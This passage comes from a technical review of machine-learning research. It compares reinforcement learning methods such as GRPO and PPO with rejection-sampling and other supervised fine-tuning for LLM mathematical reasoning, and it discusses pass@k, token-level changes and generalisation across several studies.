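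Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested RAFT, the repeated filtering method described earlier, against newer RL algorithms. In each iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems from a pool of about 860,000. RAFT then used SFT to train the model on the correct answers. A variant, RAFT++, added PPO's probability ratio and clipping to account for changes in the policy between updates on the same batch. The scores below are average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

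| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | not reported |
| Reinforce (plain policy gradient) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. On the Llama model, which was already instruction-tuned, GRPO added 15.3 points and RAFT++ added 14.5, so RAFT++ achieved nearly all of the gain without training on wrong answers. But RAFT++ is itself close to RL, because its loss is PPO's loss with an advantage of one for correct answers and zero for wrong ones. RAFT with the ordinary SFT loss trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on Llama.

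Xiong and colleagues trace most of GRPO's lead over Reinforce to prompts on which every sampled answer is wrong. The Reinforce runs scored right answers +1 and wrong ones −1, so when all four answers to a prompt were wrong, training discouraged those answers without reinforcing a better one. GRPO gives such prompts no weight. In tests on the Llama model, removing them from Reinforce raised the training reward more than any other single change, while removing prompts with only correct answers did little. The researchers show this effect as curves and don't give a percentage for it. GRPO's full lead over Reinforce is 4.2 points on Llama and 2.4 on Qwen.

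This finding can't explain why GRPO beats RAFT, because RAFT trains only on correct answers and so also ignores prompts whose answers are all wrong. Nor does it explain why Reinforce did not improve when each prompt's average reward was subtracted, since that change gives those same prompts zero weight.

### A controlled comparison that favours GRPO

Chaudhry found a much larger gap in a smaller and more tightly controlled experiment, in which Qwen3-4B-Base had to filter, transform and summarise a range of integers. In one problem, the model must take the numbers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, then keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse their digits and find the lower median, which is 652. A program generates the problems and calculates the answers.

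Before training, Chaudhry sampled eight answers per problem from the base model. Problems with six or more right answers counted as easy, those with two to five as medium, and the rest as hard. One training set had 100 easy problems and another had 100 of mixed difficulty. A third, the curated set, kept the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model had answered correctly at least once but not every time. A GRPO group for such a problem is likely to contain both right and wrong answers.

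For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the base model wrote 192 answers to each problem, and training then made several passes over the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, and at each step the model wrote eight new answers to each of eight problems. Both methods trained a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), with three random seeds for each training set. Chaudhry used 27 runs to tune rejection-sampling fine-tuning, trying nine combinations of learning rate and number of passes for each training set. GRPO had no tuning runs and used an existing recipe with a few changes, so any bias from tuning should have favoured rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

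The table shows greedy accuracy on 300 new problems, a third from each difficulty level. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training set | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

Chaudhry had registered the curated comparison before training, along with predictions and a criterion for what would count as a difference. GRPO led with every seed, with a 95% interval of 6.7 to 15.1 points for its lead. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning barely changed the base model's greedy accuracy. It raised accuracy on answers sampled at a temperature of 1 from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but the model may only have learned to finish its answers properly. A GRPO run that rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong, reached 60.3% on the same measure.

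That format-only run scored 63.7% on greedy accuracy, and a run with random rewards scored 47.7%, both below the base model. GRPO's gain on this task therefore depended on checking correctness. On GSM8K, however, the format-only run scored 93.2%, about the same as the ordinary GRPO runs and well above the base model's 88.0%, so the apparent transfer to word problems could be mostly due to format.

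GRPO made the model more reliable without increasing the share of problems it could solve with many attempts. Given 64 tries at each of 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0% at least once, and the GRPO models solved 95.7% to 96.7%.

Answers longer than 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, which hurt GRPO more because its models wrote longer answers. GRPO's models reached the limit on 1.3% to 10.3% of test problems, depending on the run, compared with at most 3.3% for rejection-sampling fine-tuning. GRPO still leads by 6.0 to 7.8 points when every cut-off answer is counted against it. On a separate set of harder problems, the limit cut off 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores.

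Chaudhry added the easy and mixed comparisons, the truncation checks and a test of repeated filtering after seeing the first test results. The registered comparison was also supposed to sample equally for both methods, but GRPO used 19,200 answers and filtering had 14,016. This probably matters little, because the gaps between the methods were similar on the easy and mixed sets, where both had 19,200. Running the same model on a different machine changed its test score by up to 2.3 points, which is small compared with GRPO's lead but large enough to obscure some of the other effects.

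The experiment covers one synthetic task and one base model. Chaudhry acknowledges that the filtered baseline could have been stronger, because it sampled only once and kept far more answers to easy problems than to hard ones. Both choices are among the possible causes of the gap.

### Fresh samples

To test the value of fresh samples, Chaudhry ran three rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the curated set, with each later round sampling from the newly trained model. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, closing about 30% of the 10.9-point gap to GRPO. The share was similar for answers sampled at a temperature of 1, where single-round filtering scored 51.2%, repeated filtering 58.5% and GRPO 76.3%.

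That share could be too high or too low. The repeated version trained on more correct answers and for more updates, so freshness may not explain the whole 3.2-point difference, which is not far above the variation between machines. But GRPO refreshed its sampling model 300 times, so three rounds may provide only part of the benefit.

In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO on mathematics did as well with a refresh every 100 updates as with one after every update. If the same were true of filtering, a few more rounds would provide most of the benefit of fresh samples. But DPO also trains on wrong answers, so the comparison doesn't show how often a method that discards them needs to resample.

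### Learning from failures

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, isolated the effect of wrong answers while still drawing fresh samples from the model during training. One run trained the model only on its correct answers, and another trained it only to make its wrong answers less likely. Both used 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The table shows the percentage of MATH test problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one try and at least once in 256 tries.

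| Training | 1 try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 |
| Both, with correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 |

On a single try, training on correct answers alone came within 2.2 points of GRPO on MATH and was about a point ahead on the smaller competition sets AIME 2025 and AMC23. Training on incorrect answers as well therefore made little difference to the first answer, provided the model kept producing new samples during training. It made more difference over many tries, because the model trained only on correct answers gave less varied answers.

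The result was different for Qwen3-4B, which the team trained and tested with its thinking mode for long reasoning turned off. Training on correct answers did not improve the model and clearly lowered some scores. Training on wrong answers raised its single-try score on MATH to 94.0%, and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, both close to the 94.5% it gets with thinking turned on. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a limit of training on correct answers, which reinforces the model's currently most common style of answer even when the model can produce a better one.

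The policy gradient derived earlier implies that the two halves of the training signal have identical expected updates on fresh samples, so it is surprising that they behave so differently. The differences must come from training on limited samples, often with several updates per batch.

Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, and the model writes each of them half the time. Training on correct answers reinforces whichever solution the model happens to write. These effects cancel on average, but one solution can become more likely by chance, and the other is then written, and so reinforced, less often. Training only on wrong answers doesn't change the probability of either solution. When the model does write a wrong answer, training lowers the probability of the wrong tokens and spreads the freed probability over the alternatives, with the most going to those that were already most likely.

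Xiong and colleagues observed the same loss of variety in RAFT++. It improved faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed as its answers became more alike, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28 let unlikely tokens gain more probability in each batch. This kept the answers more varied without training on failures, and it improved the later stages of training.

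*NFT*, the supervised loss that also uses failures, treats the old policy as a mixture of two distributions, one over its correct answers and one over its wrong answers, weighted according to its success rate. Once the old policy and the success rate are known, either distribution determines the other. The method can therefore improve the distribution over correct answers by using maximum likelihood to fit the wrong ones. With Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, it beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning and matched or exceeded GRPO. *NFT* concludes that online filtering trails RL mostly because it ignores failures, but Zhu and colleagues' single-try scores support only a weaker claim.

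Which failures a model trains on also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) reviews evidence that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers, and proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Xiong and colleagues also suspect that judging failure by the final answer alone is too coarse, since a response can contain mostly sound reasoning with one slip.

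### Filtering by difficulty

Work on models that process images had suggested that RL has an advantage because it implicitly selects problems of medium difficulty. If that were the main cause, training a supervised method on the same problems should close most of the gap.

Chaudhry registered a prediction of this result, but it was wrong. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning scored 2.7 points lower on the curated problems than on the full mixed set. The drop is close to the machine noise, so curation may not do harm, but there is no sign that it helps. Curation also made no clear difference to GRPO, which already filters as it trains. GRPO ignores groups with identical scores, and on the mixed set their share rose from under 30% at the start of training to over 60% at the end.

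### Weight on hard problems

Filtering and GRPO give the same problems different weights. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 in the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers (7.5%) that filtering kept for training. GRPO sampled eight answers every time it drew a problem, and it gives a rare success a much larger advantage than a common one. The test scores fit this explanation, since hard test problems accounted for 85% of GRPO's gain from training on the mixed set. The base model solved 29.0% of those problems, the model trained with GRPO on the mixed set solved 58.0%, and none of the single-round filtered models solved more than 29.7%.

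*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) makes a related criticism of RAFT, that using a fixed number of samples per problem works poorly for hard problems. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, four samples will include a correct answer only about 4% of the time. Sampling more on hard problems, or limiting the number of answers kept from easy ones, might help. NFT makes the correction in its supervised loss, which gives a problem with a 10% success rate nine times as much weight as one with a 90% success rate.

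But extra weight on hard problems can't be the whole explanation. In Chaudhry's experiments, training with GRPO on easy problems alone raised accuracy on hard test problems from 29.0% to 40.7%. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on the same easy problems produced no such gain. Something else in GRPO's procedure, such as its use of failed attempts or its constantly refreshed samples, must have contributed.

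### A stronger supervised method

Filtering can only use answers the model produces on its own, so Karan and colleagues instead revise expert solutions towards text that the base model is more likely to write. For each revision, they cut the current solution at a random point and have the base model, given the expert's solution, continue it in its own words. Finally, they run ordinary SFT on the revised solutions.

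One experiment compared several methods of training Qwen2.5-3B on 8,230 of the harder MATH problems. In self-distillation, the model learns from a copy of itself that can see an expert's solution. UFT is an RL method that uses the expert's solution while generating answers. All scores are single-try accuracy.

| Training | Harder MATH problems | AMC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 13.3% | 57.9% |
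| SFT on the original solutions | 24.3% | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| Self-distillation | 26.7% | 8.4% | 52.4% |
| GRPO | 45.7% | 24.9% | 80.8% |
| UFT | 47.0% | 29.3% | 74.6% |
| SFT on the rewritten solutions | 49.5% | 27.7% | 78.2% |
| The same, then GRPO | 54.5% | 24.1% | 83.0% |

SFT had harmed the model, but it rivalled RL once the solutions were rewritten, with no change to the loss. The solutions have to be rewritten for the particular model being trained. A Qwen model trained on solutions rewritten for Olmo, another model family, did worse than all the baselines.

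GRPO had no access to the expert solutions, so UFT is the fairer RL comparison. Training on the rewritten data gave scores 2.5 points higher than UFT on the harder MATH problems, a small difference on a test of 1,024 problems, and 1.6 points lower on AMC. The team tuned the SFT runs over several learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of passes, but ran GRPO and UFT with default settings.

The largest reported lead is on MATH500, where SFT on the rewritten solutions scored 58.2% and GRPO scored 31.3%. That comparison is doubtful because MATH500 comes from the same collection of problems and includes easier ones, so a model that solves 45.7% of the harder problems should score well above 31.3%. Differences in answer format or answer extraction may have distorted the result.

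The gains were smaller outside mathematics. On chemistry questions, SFT on the rewritten solutions scored 66.0%, compared with 61.8% for both ordinary SFT and self-distillation. On medical questions it scored 45.8%, slightly below self-distillation at 46.6%. Neither test included GRPO. The rewriting also takes a lot of computation, though it is done only once per data set. By the paper's formula, rewriting a solution of the maximum length requires generating at least 148,000 tokens, as many as in 80 full-length answers.

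The last row of the table shows that applying GRPO after the improved SFT added another five points on the harder MATH problems but lowered the AMC score. In this experiment, better supervised data gave RL a better starting point, and RL still brought further gains.

### Why the studies disagree

The gap between RL (GRPO or PPO) and filtering varies with how often the filtering method samples from an updated model. The table shows RL's lead in single-try accuracy, in percentage points.

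| Study | Rounds of sampling for the filtered method | Training problems | RL's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, after SFT | Two | GSM8K training set | −4 (7B), −2 (13B) |
| Xiong and colleagues, ordinary RAFT | Every iteration | Pool of about 860,000 | 4.0 (Qwen), 2.5 (Llama) |
| Zhu and colleagues, correct answers only | Every iteration | 7,500 | 2.2 on MATH |
| Chaudhry, one draw | One | 73 to 100 | 8.4 to 10.9 |
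| Chaudhry, repeated | Three | 73 | 7.7 |

The experiment by Wu and colleagues described earlier fits the same pattern. Their rejection-sampling run used a single draw from the starting model and trailed GRPO by eight points. The exception is the experiment by Havrilla and colleagues, in which filtering did better with only two rounds. But they sampled 96 solutions per question in each round, used many more questions than Chaudhry, and compared filtering with PPO instead of GRPO.

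The size of the problem set probably also matters. Chaudhry's filtered models trained on the same solutions repeatedly, making four or eight passes over answers to at most 100 problems. With a pool of 860,000 problems, repetition is rare, and new problems provide variety even if a filtered method discards failed answers.

Tuning can't explain Chaudhry's result, because all the tuning went to the method that lost. It could explain some of the advantage over RL that Karan and colleagues report, since they tuned only the winning method. Xiong and colleagues report tuning every algorithm, which makes the small gap they found more credible.

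The starting model's score also affects how large a gain looks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 41.3% on MATH500 before training in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, while Zhu and colleagues measured 63.2% for the same model on the full MATH test set, using a different prompt and less randomness in sampling. Part of the improvement from 41.3% may therefore come from better formatting and steadier output, which any of the methods can teach. Chaudhry's base model already scored 67.3% with greedy decoding. That removes much of the easy gain, so differences between the methods come mainly from the harder problems.

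None of these studies ran a filtered baseline with new samples at every step and a similar number of correct answers from each problem. Chaudhry's results suggest that such a baseline is needed, and Chaudhry names both changes as possible improvements but did not have the computing budget to test them.

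## Measurements of what reinforcement learning changes

The experiments above compare final scores. Other studies compare the same model before and after RL to see which problems it can solve only afterward and which tokens it chooses differently. If RL mainly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do, a method that uses less compute may achieve the same result.

### One try and many tries

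The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ has a chance of $1-(1-p)^k$ of solving it within $k$ tries. Suppose a test has only two problems, and RL makes the model much better at A but worse at B:

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
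| Before RL | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.8% |

The average score on one try more than doubles, but the model now rarely solves B even in 100 tries. It can still solve B, since 10,000 tries would almost certainly produce a correct answer. A low pass@k shows that correct answers are rare, but no finite number of tries can show that the model never produces one.

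Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in public RL-trained models for mathematics, code and image-based problems. The RL models solved more problems on the first try, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained counterpart at 128 tries. The starting models for code had already been fine-tuned, so the pattern isn't limited to raw pretrained models. Chaudhry's GRPO models likewise solved slightly fewer problems than their base model in 64 tries.

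Yue and colleagues also ran GRPO themselves, training Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems. The table shows the percentage solved.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

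The first 150 training steps more than doubled the single-try score and lowered the score at 256 tries by less than a point. Most of the loss on new problems came later, when further training hardly improved the single-try score. The base model leads at 256 tries on some benchmarks, but on MATH500, models trained with six different RL algorithms all scored slightly higher than it did, at 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%.

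Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets a limit on what current RL can achieve. On AIME 2024, their RL model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the base model solved all of those and four more. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the RL model solved 20, including one that the base model didn't.

Yue and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens of a text. The RL model's answers to two AIME problems had low perplexity under the base model, which they take as a sign that the base model could have written those answers. But perplexity averages over all the tokens, so one very improbable token barely changes it. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. If the solution depends on that token, the base model will almost never write the solution.

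### Lucky guesses, short runs and new combinations

With enough tries, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 tries. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts a try as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. Another language model judges the reasoning. By this measure, an RL-trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters beat its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024.

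Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They read the base model's correct answers to problems it solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and to five of six from AIME. Guessing also can't explain their results on code, because a program has to pass tests. But Wen and colleagues cite another group's RL model that kept its lead on a coding benchmark, so the evidence on code is mixed. Luck probably inflates the base models' scores on AIME without explaining the whole pattern.

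Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely even when the reward checks only the answer, as long as correct reasoning leads to right answers more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose 20% of a model's samples reason correctly, and 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the rest. Correct reasoning then accounts for 69% of the right answers, so rewarding right answers makes it more common. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning benefits in the same way, so the proof doesn't favour RL over filtering.

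ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, addresses the separate objection that earlier RL runs were too short and too narrow for the model to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team saw new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also acknowledged some loss in pass@k. In the 450-step run above, the model got worse at 256 tries, but that run reused the same 2,000 mathematics problems. If longer training does help, it probably needs more varied problems as well.

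RL might also teach a model to combine skills it already has, rather than only making its existing solutions more likely. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The paper represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, the model could solve puzzles with more numbers than it had seen in training, using trees of new shapes. The model learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones.

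*Composition-RL* (2026) uses RL to train models on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% after this training, compared with 40.3% after RL on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%.

Training on separate skills seems to be much less effective than training on problems that combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two skills after RL but, in almost all cases, failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills transfers less well to combined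 tasks. RL can therefore teach new combinations when the training problems reward them. But these comparisons vary the training problems, so they don't show that supervised training on the same problems would fail.

### Which tokens change

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared four public RL-trained models token by token with their base models, which had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Each base model answered the MATH-500 problems with greedy decoding, and at every position the study checked which token the RL-trained model would have chosen after the same text.

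The RL model and the base model chose different tokens at only about 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, the RL model usually chose the base model's second or third most likely token, and the base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times higher than elsewhere. A table by Akgül and colleagues shows that the RL model chose a token outside the base model's five most likely at 0.01% to 0.12% of positions, or about 1% to 3% of the positions where the models differed, although their text says this never happened.

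They then had the base model write again, but replaced its token with the RL model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly, as it was guaranteed to do. With no randomness in the sampling, every token is the one the RL model would have chosen, so the combined system writes the RL model's own answer. They nevertheless present the match as proof that the few changed tokens cause the whole gain.

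In a more informative version of the test, the team used the RL model's token only where the base model's entropy was above a threshold, and kept the base model's token everywhere else, even where the two disagreed. This matched the RL model in one of the four pairs, came close in another and recovered part of the gain in the other two. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a good guide to where RL makes a difference.

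The change made by RL could also be captured with few parameters. The team trained adapters with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model to imitate the RL model's token probabilities on 100 problems. The adapted models matched the RL models' accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K. A change this small may also limit how much a model forgets.

### ReasonMaxxer

Akgül and colleagues used these findings to design ReasonMaxxer, a training method with no online sampling:

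1. The base model writes 20 solutions to each of 150 mathematics problems, and a program checks the answers.
2. The team keeps 50 problems that the model solved at least once but not every time, which gives 1,000 solutions.
3. They mark the few percent of tokens at which the base model's entropy was highest.
4. Each solution gets an advantage, calculated as in GRPO.
5. One pass of training makes the marked tokens more likely in right solutions and less likely in wrong ones. At all other positions, a KL penalty keeps the model close to the base model.

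Only a small adapter changes during training. The table compares ReasonMaxxer with the best-scoring public RL model that the team tested for each base model. Scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and most of the RL costs are estimates.

| Starting model | Before | RL | ReasonMaxxer | Cost of RL | Cost of ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% | 28.2% | $200 | $4 |
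| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 48.5% | 47.2% | $6,300 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9% | 46.1% | 46.3% | $600 | $5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 43.6% | 44.0% | $103,000 | $25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 40.6% | 47.6% | $4,600 | $4 |

Akgül and colleagues call their method, ReasonMaxxer, RL-free. It does not sample online, but it scores answers as GRPO does and, like GRPO, learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. Training only on correct solutions raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 29.8% to 39.8%, while the full method raised it to 50.2%. This is evidence that a single batch of samples can be enough, and it supports the earlier finding that discarding wrong answers hurts performance.

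The comparison with RL is less reliable, because the public models came from different teams that used different data and prompts. The RL-trained Qwen3-4B scored 74.6% on MATH-500 but only 5.0% on AMC, where the untrained model scored 21.6%. This drop suggests that the test prompt didn't suit the model or that the scoring program failed to read its answers. Without the two competition benchmarks, AMC and AIME, the RL model leads ReasonMaxxer by about 59% to 57%.

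The low starting scores are another problem. In this study, Qwen3-4B scored 51.4% on MATH-500 before training and 66.0% after training with ReasonMaxxer. But what appears to be the same base model scored 71.1% in an October 2026 study that used a different prompt. Some of ReasonMaxxer's gain may therefore come from teaching the model to finish its answers in the expected format.

### Choosing the right token

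The October study, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), ran a version of the token swap whose result was not guaranteed. Where the base model and the RL model preferred the same next token, the study sampled from the base model, so its choice could vary. Where they disagreed, it used the RL model's preferred token. On 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% on a single try and its GRPO-trained version solved 19.3%. The mixture solved 18.4%, about 90% of the gain, and took only 4% of its tokens from the RL model.

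Those tokens affected everything that followed. The base model's answers averaged 3,248 tokens and the RL model's 6,504, while the mixture's came to 6,217. Zhang and colleagues then tried to get the same gain without the RL model's choices:

| Method, applied to Qwen3-4B-Base | Solved on one try |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 10.0% |
| Forcing "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's top token at later disagreements | 14.7% |
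| Forcing "Wait" at fixed kinds of position | 4.5% |
| RL model's token at every disagreement | 18.4% |

The RL model normally begins its responses with "Alright", and making the base model start the same way recovered about a third of the gain from RL. The RL model also often writes "Wait", usually before checking its work, but inserting that word by rule hurt performance. Power sampling, which makes the base model's likeliest responses even likelier, added two to four points on MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

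The paper's subtitle describes the RL model's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". This agrees with Akgül and colleagues that few tokens change, but differs on which part of the problem is difficult. Zhang and colleagues could predict from the base model's confidence where RL would change its probabilities most, but none of their rules could predict which token to use there. They didn't test ReasonMaxxer, which tries to learn which token to use from right and wrong solutions. On AIME 2024, ReasonMaxxer raised Qwen3-4B only from 8.3% to 9.6%, while Zhang and colleagues' GRPO run raised their base model from 12.5% to 23.1%. The prompts differed, but ReasonMaxxer doesn't seem to have matched good RL on hard problems.

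The swap also complicates the pass@k debate. After 256 tries, the base model and the RL model had each solved about 61% of the AIME problems, and the mixture had solved 67.5%. The mixture's lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. RL seems to have taught the model useful choices but made its answers less varied, so the RL model's pass@k understates what it learned.

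### Selecting a strategy and improving it

If RL only selects among solutions the base model already has, it shouldn't help a model that knows just one way to solve a problem. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) separates selection from improvement using arithmetic problems in which invented symbols replace the numbers. In evaluation problems, the model applies a list of operations to a number. In inversion problems, it gets the result and has to find the starting number.

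The team used SFT to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve problems with two to five steps by working forwards through the operations, backwards from the result, or either way at random. They then ran GRPO on problems of the same length or on longer ones with six to nine steps. The table shows single-try accuracy on the longer problems.

| Training | Forward only: evaluation | Forward only: inversion | Backward only: evaluation | Backward only: inversion | Both: evaluation | Both: inversion |
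|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 97.1% | 10.7% | 11.9% | 38.9% | 64.3% | 27.1% |
| Then RL on short problems | 91.7% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 25.6% | 91.5% | 32.2% |
| Then RL on longer problems | 99.3% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 94.1% |

The model that knew both strategies learned within about 40 updates to work forwards on evaluation problems and backwards on inversion problems. This selection between strategies produced most of the gain. The backward-only model had no second strategy to select, but RL on longer problems still raised its inversion score from 38.9% to 96.0% by making it much better at the method it already knew. This result counts against the claim by Akgül and colleagues that RL is policy selection and "not capability learning", unless selection includes any change in which token the model prefers.

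RL never produced a strategy that was missing from the SFT data. The forward-only model stayed at about 11% on long inversion problems, however it was trained. On chained problems, RL extended two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if the SFT data included some two-part examples. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, in which RL taught a model to combine skills it had learned separately. The experiment doesn't compare RL with filtered SFT, so the improvement might not require RL either.

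### Small changes and long tasks

A small change in tokens doesn't show that a method without RL could have found it. Akgül and colleagues used a finished RL model to count the changes, and their adapters copied such a model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a typical answer contained about 250 replacements. Most only changed the wording, and nothing in the base model indicated which of the others mattered.

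Even if every token in the RL model's answer is among the base model's five most likely, the base model may almost never write the whole answer. If a solution depends on ten choices, and the base model makes each of them 20% of the time, it will make all ten about once in ten million tries, which is too rare for any practical pass@k test to detect.

This matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose RL raises a model's success rate at each step from 90% to 99%, and a task fails if any step does. The chance of completing a 10-step task rises from 35% to 90%, which looks like an improvement in reliability. For a 200-step task, it rises from less than one in a billion to 13%, which would appear as a new ability in any pass@k test. Agents that use tools face tasks like this, since the output of one call often determines what they should do next. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so these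 numbers are only illustrative.

Most of the measurements above come from mathematics problems answered in a single turn, and none of the models has more than 32 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL might go beyond the base model if it could interact with an environment over many turns. ReasonMaxxer needs problems that the base model solves at least once in 20 tries. If the base model never completes a long task, a single batch of samples contains no successes to learn from. RL has the same difficulty at first, but it can start with shorter tasks and draw new samples as the model improves. Repeated rounds of ReasonMaxxer or filtered SFT might also do this, but these studies didn't test them on long tasks.

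## Experiments on generalisation and forgetting

Most of the scores so far come from test problems that resemble the training problems. Supporters of RL also make the broader claim that it teaches a model skills that carry over to new situations and leaves its other abilities intact, while SFT teaches the model to copy its examples. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim about new situations by changing the rules of a task after training.

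### New rules and new scenes

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images. In their card game, the model got four playing cards and had to write an equation that used each card's number once and equalled 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets. It learned to answer with compass directions, such as "northeast", and in the test had to answer with relative turns, such as "slightly left".

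Both tasks also had a version with images, which let the team change the scene without changing the rules. In the card task, the model trained on black cards and was tested on red ones. In the route task, it trained on routes in New York and was tested on routes in other cities.

The team first trained the model with SFT. They then gave one copy more SFT and another PPO, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives scores under the changed conditions, in per cent. The navigation scores under the new rule are based on individual steps, and the card-game scores are based on whole games.

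| Test | Starting model | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new rule, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, new rule, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, new rule, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, new rule, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card game, new colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

RL raised every score and more SFT lowered them all, by widely varying amounts. The largest gain was on new cities, where RL beat the benchmark's previous best result of 44.0%. However, all three scores in that row are multiples of one eighteenth, so the test may contain as few as 18 routes.

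In the card game with a new rule, RL gained only three or four points. Even that gain depended on letting the model try again after a verifier responded to each answer. Under the new rule, RL improved performance on the text version by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking and by 0.5 points with one.

SFT reduced accuracy in the text version of navigation from 81% to about 1%, far below random guessing among a handful of turns. The model had probably kept answering with compass directions, which would mean it had stopped following the instructions in the prompt but had not necessarily lost the ability to navigate.

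RL still needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the verifier couldn't score. They note that DeepSeek's work on R1 suggests SFT is unnecessary with a different base model, so the need for it depends on the base model. If too much SFT had overfitted a model to the old rule, RL couldn't restore its performance under the new one.

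### Better data for SFT

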